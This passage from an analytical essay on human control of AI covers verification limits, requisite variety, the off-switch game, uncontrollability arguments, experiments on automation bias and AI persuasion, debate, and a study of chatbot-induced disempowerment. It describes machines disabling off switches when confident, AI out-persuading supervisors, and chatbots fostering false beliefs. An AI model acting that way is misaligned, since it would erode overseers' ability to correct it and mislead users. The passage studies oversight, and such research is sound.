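In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares the theorem to the well-known fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, which does not stop mathematicians from proving Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, no procedure can check every program, but engineers have proved that a particular operating system does what its designers intended. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, yet nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. Designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, even if it surpassed people at every task they normally face.

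Melo and colleagues suggest building AI systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe, using only operations that preserve the proof. Their simplest example is a neural network that does a fixed amount of calculation for each input and so always stops. In principle someone could check it by trying every input, but an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. Even at 100 bits, about a dozen letters, a computer testing a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years.

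It takes much less work to test each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs as long as someone can write a program that recognises them. Such a program is easy to write if the output only has to be a number between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that tests whether an economic plan will harm anyone.

Loops can also break the guarantee. A language model with a word limit always stops, but an agent that keeps calling the model until it finishes a task may not. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They point out that this makes it possible to check the agent but does not by itself make it safe.

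Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted systems and rejected them. They think that formal checking suits narrow jobs like scheduling trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so limited. This may be true, but it is a prediction about useful AI that their theorem does not support. They also give an example of how quickly checking becomes difficult. Among all simple machines with a given number of internal states, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, the busy beaver for five states was unknown because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of the candidates. An online group of researchers settled the matter in 2024. People can therefore solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, but this one took decades, and any modern AI system is vastly more complicated than a machine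 with five states.

A system that rewrites itself is harder to check than a fixed one. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a fixed, finite system could be checked at one moment, although this might take impossibly long. But he argues that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. This is a serious problem for recursive self-improvement. Designers could respond as before, by building a system that adopts only changes that come with a proof of safety. But it would miss many improvements that it couldn't prove safe, and a competitor without the restriction might overtake it.

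Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using a second AI to check the first would not solve the problem. He thinks any AI able to audit a general AI would have to be just as general, so it would need its own auditor, and so on without end. He overlooks that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, a short program can check every line of a proof that the programmer could never have discovered. A weak checker might therefore be able to audit a strong machine if the machine had to supply a proof.

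Someone would still have to state in mathematical terms what the machine must not do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) raises this difficulty about Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a formal safety rule, a mathematical model of the world, and a program that checks the AI against both. The guarantee would hold only if the rule and the model were good enough. For example, a proof that a machine will never release a certain chemical does not protect against a more dangerous one that the people who wrote the rule had not heard of.

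### Too few responses

A simple calculation illustrates Ashby's law of requisite variety, one of the conditions of control. Suppose the temperature outside can take 12 values, from 0 to 11 degrees, and an unheated room is always as cold as the air outside. A heater can add 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. The owner wants to keep the room at one temperature, but the best she can do is to keep it at 3 degrees when it is between 0 and 3 outside, at 7 degrees when it is between 4 and 7, and at 11 degrees when it is higher. Her 4 responses reduce 12 disturbances to 3 outcomes, the fewest possible with this heater.

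The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to different outcomes. Each response can therefore bring only one disturbance to a given outcome. With 4 responses, at most 4 disturbances can end in the same outcome, so 12 disturbances must lead to at least 12/4 = 3 outcomes.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses, and K the variety that passive protection such as insulation removes. The formula measures variety by logarithms, so it subtracts where the example divides. In bits, the 12 disturbances have a variety of about 3.6 and the 4 responses a variety of 2, which leaves about 1.6, the logarithm of 3. If insulation reduced the number of different disturbances that reached the room from 12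 to 6, the owner could limit the room to two temperatures.

The owner also needs information. Another entry on the same site, *Law of Requisite Variety*, gives a second reading of the law, in which someone's ability to select appropriately depends on how much information they have. If her thermometer showed only "cold" or "mild", she could use at most two of her four settings, and the room would have at least six temperatures.

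A person who oversees a fast AI system has too few responses and too little information. Suppose, for illustration, that the system makes one yes-or-no decision every second, and its overseer can give it one of four instructions every minute. The system could make 2^60 sequences of decisions in a minute. If her instructions work like the heater, they can reduce that number by at most a factor of four, to 2^58.

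The overseer may still have all the control she needs. Under the law, outcomes count as different even if nobody cares which one happens, and nearly all of those sequences might be equally good ways to deliver the same parcels. The law's assumption also fails when one response has the same result whatever the disturbance. A fuse cuts the power whether the fault is in the kettle or the toaster. An off switch works the same way, so one switch could prevent any disaster the overseer noticed in time.

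Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as a truth about the world may overlook good ways of controlling things. He seems right that counting responses cannot show whether a machine is controllable. But the law shows that a slow overseer can't choose a fast system's actions one at a time. She has to limit beforehand what it can do, or be able to stop it before it does harm.

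### Borrowing variety from AI assistants

AI assistants could supply many of the missing responses. If an assistant had 3 responses and could combine each with any of the owner's 4, together they would have 12, which could be enough to match 12 disturbances. Similarly, 60 assistants that each needed a minute to review an action could keep up with a system that acted once a second.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger from AI is manageable, predicts that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that the assistants will block these attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract his reasoning from a podcast interview.

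The variety the overseer borrows from her assistants helps only if they use it as she would want. She no longer has to follow one fast system, but she now depends on 60 assistants whose reviews she can't check one by one. Having several assistants review the same action helps most if they fail independently. Suppose three assistants each miss 10% of harmful actions, and half of each one's misses come from a blind spot they all share, perhaps because they are copies of the same model. All three will then miss about 5% of harmful actions, instead of the 0.1% they would miss if their failures were independent, and adding more copies would barely help because they would have the same blind spot.

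### The off-switch game

An off switch is useful only if the machine doesn't disable it, and a machine with almost any goal seems to have a reason to do so. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines when a machine would do better to leave the switch working.

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative. The robot's only aim is to produce as much value for her as it can, but it doesn't know U. It can act without consulting her, which produces U, or switch itself off, which produces 0. It can also tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

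Suppose she always makes the right choice. She allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting produces U or 0, whichever is larger. That is written max(U, 0). It is never less than U and never less than 0. Since this is true for every value of U, it is also true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of the better of the other two options. So the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks U could be positive and could also be negative.

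In an invented example, U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person stops the action when it would do harm.

Waiting is worthwhile only because the person's decision depends on U. If a random fault rather than a person switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

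People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below one third.

Blocking good actions reduces the value of waiting more than allowing the same share of bad ones. If a person blocks a share f of the good actions and allows a share m of the bad ones, waiting is worth 8 − 8f − 4m. She is worth waiting for if she never blocks a good action, even if she misses most of the bad ones, but not if she blocks more than half of the good actions, even if she catches every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

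### When the machine is sure

Every adult might look like that toddler to a much more capable machine. The machine might also be much surer of what people want than the robot in the example. Both would weaken its reason to wait. If the action is good with probability p, and the values are still +10 and −20, waiting beats acting at once only if e is less than 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
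|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Once a machine has learned all it can from people about what they want, it has no further reason to defer to them. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. If the machine has learned correctly, people lose the power to overrule it but still get good results. A machine that is confident but mistaken is more dangerous. Suppose a robot puts the probability that its action is good at 0.999 when it is actually 0.8, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot will act at once, for an expected value of 4, when waiting for the person's decision would have an expected value of 7.4.

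Designers could give the machine a stronger reason to wait by making it less sure of itself, but this would also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that adding uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They infer that it will be harder to give machines a reason to accept oversight as their decisions become more complex.

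Later papers change some of the game's assumptions. The original paper assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors, and these are usually unrealistic, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players who cannot see everything. This matters for superintelligence because a person who can't see what the machine sees will probably misjudge more of its proposals.

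Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

The result also assumes that the robot aims to do what is best for the person. If its only aim were to fetch coffee, her decision to switch it off would give it no information relevant to that aim. So the game shows that a very capable machine could have a reason to accept correction, but companies would have to build in the aim of doing what is best for the person, and they can't yet do this reliably.

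### Is superintelligence uncontrollable?

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control a superintelligence. He says that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that they could, although computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because people who could control it could also control easier cases. He concludes that people can at best make AI safer, never 100% safe, and that anything less than 100% is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

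In the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, and that people would get no second chance if it failed.

No known law rules out a machine that stays safe in the way that a law of physics rules out perpetual motion. The undecidability theorem does not rule one out, because it leaves open whether people can check the particular machine they decide to build. Yampolskiy himself quotes an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is himself worried about AI: anyone who says that safe AI is impossible is making a claim about every design that anyone will ever think of, so one working design would refute it.

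Critics can also reject the demand for 100% safety, since a machine isn't necessarily dangerous just because nobody has proved it safe. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use their phones even though nobody has proved that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They think that a checker for superintelligence would, at best, have an error rate that was "arbitrarily small, yet positive". The long-term risk depends on how small that rate is. If a machine had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over a century would be 63%. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, it would be 1%. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 2%, however long the machine ran. So lasting safety doesn't require perfect software, but failures must be very rare or quickly become rarer.

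Großmann doubts that making failures rare will be enough. A system that fails once in a million actions and takes a billion actions a day will fail about a thousand times a day, and some failures may spread as systems copy themselves or interact. People could live with a thousand failures a day if they could correct each one, as banks do with mistaken payments, but not if any one of them could be irreversible. Koçak and colleagues find that whether failures can be corrected is one of the main points on which Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree, along with how fast AI will improve. They agree about what AI can do now, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

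The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reaches a conclusion close to Yampolskiy's in *Control Inversion* (2025), but without relying on a theorem. He argues that a superintelligence would absorb power instead of giving it to the people who built it. Controlling one would be a contest against an opponent that was faster and better at strategy. Even if it meant well, it would think too fast and in too complicated a way for humans to have meaningful control. Competition would also push companies and governments to give it more and more authority.

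The off-switch game partly answers the claim that control must be a contest, since a machine with the right aim and enough uncertainty would gain by accepting correction. Aguirre's point about speed is convincing if control means approving each decision, but less so if it means setting limits and being able to stop the machine. His point about competition weakens both replies, because a company in a race may release a machine before anyone knows how to give it the right aim, and may remove limits that slow it down.

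Yampolskiy's argument works better as a demand for evidence than as a proof of impossibility. The absence of a proof, whether of safety or of danger, does not settle whether a machine is safe. Someone has to bear the burden of proof, and with other dangerous technologies it usually falls on the builder. An aircraft maker must show that a new plane is fit to fly before it carries passengers. It has to produce test results, safety margins and an account of what happens when parts break, but it doesn't have to prove mathematically that the plane can never fail. Regulators could ask for the same kinds of evidence from a company that wanted to build a superintelligence.

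## Experiments on people who supervise machines

The hospital example and the off-switch game both depended on how often people correct a machine's mistakes and how often they overrule it when it is right, but the figures in them were invented. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments that provide more realistic figures. In most of them, people see an AI system's advice and then make the final decision.

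### Whether a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did a task separately and together. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the usual form of human oversight.

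On average across the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how widely scores vary within each group. If scores followed a bell curve, a g of 0.64 would mean that the average person with AI outscored about 74% of the people without it. But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). This is a demanding comparison, because whichever did better in a given experiment may partly have been lucky.

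The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team tested different tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

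The AI misjudged 27 of every 100 hotel reviews, and people with the final say misjudged 31. If they corrected a quarter of the AI's mistakes, or about 7, they must also have changed about 11 of its 73 correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than a machine at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. If that is right, human review will help less as machines improve. But these scores count every mistake equally, and few laboratory tasks include the kind of rare catastrophe that could justify the hospital's veto.

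In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It used 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so it does not show that supervision is getting worse. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

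AI agents found the papers for the update and extracted the numbers, under the researchers' supervision. As what they call a sanity check, the researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each stage. They also had a model from another company recheck further samples. Its decisions about which abstracts to keep matched the agents' in 90% of cases. The researchers concede that models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

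Doctors may gain little from consulting a machine, even when it outperforms them. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A later trial, in which doctors received information in stages, did find some improvement from AI, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Training doctors to use AI may increase the benefit further.

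### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

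| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are the difference between how people do with right advice and how they do with wrong advice, so they include both the harm done by the wrong advice and the loss of any help the right advice gave. Separating the two effects requires knowing how the same people do with no advice.

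*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings pointed to aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) that were not there. Working alone, inexperienced readers rated 63% of these false-alarm scans as unremarkable, but only 23% when they saw the AI's markings. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did much worse when the advice was wrong, so these results are only limited evidence that expertise protects people.

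*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. People deferred more when the advice was harder to check, which is worrying for the supervision of very capable systems, whose work will often be hard to check.

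Warnings may not solve the problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. A person's agreement with a machine also may not be an independent second opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their first reading after seeing an AI's. They sometimes changed the rating itself because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but when they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

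### Ignoring good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nearly the opposite problem in hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, to simulate work, and decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict how well each applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out both inputs.

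Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair version, and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

The professionals followed neither AI very closely, and were no more likely to follow the fair one than the generic, discriminatory one. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Yet the generic AI's bias still affected their choices. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic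 AI they discriminated against both women and Italians.

The Commission's two public summaries emphasised different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice. Both are accurate, because a supervisor who ignores most of a machine's recommendations can still let its bias through if she is no more likely to ignore the biased ones.

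The radiologists trusted the machine too much and the professionals trusted it too little, but both had trouble telling good advice from bad. Teaching people to be more or less sceptical would therefore only replace one kind of error with the other. The pay may also have distorted the hiring results, since it rewarded people for picking whoever would perform best but not for being fair, though a real employer might do the same. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

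### Review that legitimises what it does not correct

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that requiring human review can do harm even where the reviewer changes nothing. In his account, people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, but because the policies are written as if they could, agencies feel safe adopting faulty or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have had to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

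One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to commit another crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing, provided that they received written warnings about its limits and did not let it decide the sentence. This assumes that a judge who has seen the score can give it the right weight. The chest X-ray experiment gives some reason to doubt that a warning is enough.

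The experiments support Green's first step only in part, since reviewers who are better than the machine at a task do improve on it. The second step is harder to test, because laboratory experiments can't show whether an agency would have rejected a program if it hadn't been able to promise that a human would check it. But the promise is easy to make and sounds reassuring, so it has probably led some agencies to adopt programs they would otherwise have rejected.

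Review may also have purposes besides accuracy. A judge who signs a sentence has to give reasons for it, and a higher court can reject them. This has some value even if her sentences are no better than the program's, but much less if she gives reasons only to justify the program's score.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that any human oversight they propose would work, and to get public approval before they start. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. Under his proposal, an agency that wanted to use the hiring AI would first have to run something like the Joint Research Centre's experiment, and would have trouble justifying its plan if it got similar results.

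Failures of human review can be hard to prove afterwards. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can prove a reviewer was biased without knowing what an unbiased one would have decided. A biopsy can often settle whether a radiologist was right, but there is no such test for whether a hiring decision was fair, and the employer and the AI's maker may define fairness differently.

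### Help from other machines

If people cannot judge a machine's work alone, another machine might help them. In the method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a person who knows less than either. Its advocates hope that false claims will usually be easier to expose than to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with two language models that argued over a question about a story. The models had access to the story, but the human judges could see only the passages of it that the models quoted. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people with no help.

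*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged disputed statements about COVID-19. This was a harder subject than a story they had not read, because they already had views on it. They judged the statements more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue than after consulting a single AI adviser.

These results are encouraging for people who hope to supervise machines more capable than themselves. But the judges in the story experiment lacked information, which a quotation can supply. A person supervising a superintelligence might be unable to understand the evidence even if she had all of it. The experimenters also ensured that one of the two answers was correct, whereas two real advisers might both be wrong.

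The AI can also help by explaining its advice, but the evidence on this is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it explained its advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Explanations help a supervisor only if wrong advice tends to come with visibly worse explanations.

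### Machines that can change a supervisor's mind

In the off-switch game, the machine gained by waiting because the person's decision gave it evidence about whether the action was good. If the machine could persuade her to approve anything, her approval would be little evidence of that. Persuasion could therefore weaken human control even when every off switch works.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the effect in points on the scale.

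| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, compared with the control group | How much larger the AI's effect was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

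The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

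In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters a great deal for elections, where people can hear other arguments before they vote. It is less reassuring when a supervisor approves something irreversible, because she can't undo it if she later realizes she was mistaken.

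Unlike these volunteers, a safety auditor has a duty to be sceptical, can take days over a decision, and can look at records of what the system did instead of asking it. She would also know that she was dealing with a machine, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. Their own results suggest limiting how much a system may write to the person reviewing it. Debate might help too, since both sides would write equally fast and neither could win by volume alone. But the judge would have twice as much to read and would find it just as hard to tell which claims were true.

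### Tenure, stakes and institutions

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, but people supervise real machines for years. Suppose a system makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 cases and its supervisor reviews 50 cases a day. She will meet a mistake about once every 20 working days, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's study met one in nearly every third case once the wrong suggestions began. Over a long career, the supervisor might learn where the system tends to fail, or she might stop looking for mistakes. She might also lose the skill that checking requires, a loss that researchers have begun to study in clinics. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates cannot establish such long-term effects. The professionals in the hiring study also said that they seldom learn whether their decisions were right, and people who get no feedback have little chance to improve.

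The stakes were also low. The professionals in the hiring experiment earned about six euros or less from their choices, and a wrongly rated mammogram in a study harms no patient. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they might also make them more deferential to the machine, since a doctor may find a mistake easier to defend after following the machine than after overruling it.

A trial in working clinics gives some idea of how far laboratory results apply in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by specialists with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors had not simply copied the AI's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show how they would have responded to a wrong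 assessment.

The people in these experiments also had no manager, no backlog and no colleague to ask. An institution can make its supervisors better or worse than those in a laboratory. It can improve them, for example, by having two people read each scan separately before either sees the AI's rating. But a reviewer who has to clear 200 cases a day, and write a report whenever she disagrees with the machine, will probably overrule it less often than one whose manager questions reviewers who never disagree.

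## Records of deployed systems and of the 2026 incidents

Unlike most of the experiments, records of systems in ordinary use cover months or years, and the harm in them is real. But nobody randomly assigned people to use AI, so it is harder to tell what caused what. Each record is relevant to at least one of the four conditions of control: setting and resetting goals, a working control loop, enough variety of response, and aligned goals among the parts.

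### Handing over judgment in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that a chatbot was weakening its users' control over their own lives. The conversations came from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, which she would not have done on her own, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. The false belief would damage her control loop,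 because she would no longer notice what was happening. The other two would affect how her goals are set, because she would end up working toward a goal she had not set.

Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for instance, would be rated severe.

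About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential for false beliefs, which would be 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for each of the other two harms was rarer, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Personal subjects carried far more risk than technical ones. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had potential for at least one of the harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

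Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so, and most users who had adopted a false belief still held it.

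Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This bears on the alignment of goals among the parts, because a company that trained its chatbot to win approval could teach it to do things its users would later regret, much as the delivery company's bonus rewarded the driver for scanning parcels. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, the researchers picked the answers scored highest by a model that Anthropic had trained to rate answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. So training on such scores may not cause the problem, but it does not seem to correct it either.

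The problem may be growing. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal conversations cannot fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, and emotional conversations make up more of the rated conversations.

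All these figures come from Anthropic's study of its own product, graded by its own models. The researchers compared the grader with human ratings and found that over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human's. That is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a grader that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Outsiders cannot check the results by rereading the private conversations, but the researchers published the grader's instructions so that other companies could repeat the study. They also warn against treating the rates as precise. The results are unflattering to Anthropic, which is some reason to believe it did not withhold worse ones.

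### Doctors without their AI

Sharma and colleagues accept that people can lose a skill without losing control. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with a satellite navigator, as long as it works. A 2025 Polish study suggests that doctors could have similar trouble when a tool they rely on fails.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The centres' 19 experienced doctors continued to do some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Among the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4%, or 145 patients. At the earlier rate, it would have been about 184.

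Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or the season may have affected the result. This is an early warning from a single country, and the review found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

The study is relevant to variety of response. A hospital can cope with a broken machine if its doctors work just as well without it. If their unaided skill declines, the hospital can still rely on them, but they do the work less well, and they probably also become worse at catching the machine's mistakes. Some unaided practice may not be enough to prevent the decline, because the Polish doctors did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each during the later three months.

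### Robodebt and the people who could have stopped it

In 2015 the Australian government began to automate the recovery of overpaid welfare benefits, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. A computer compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then charged them for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit they had received.

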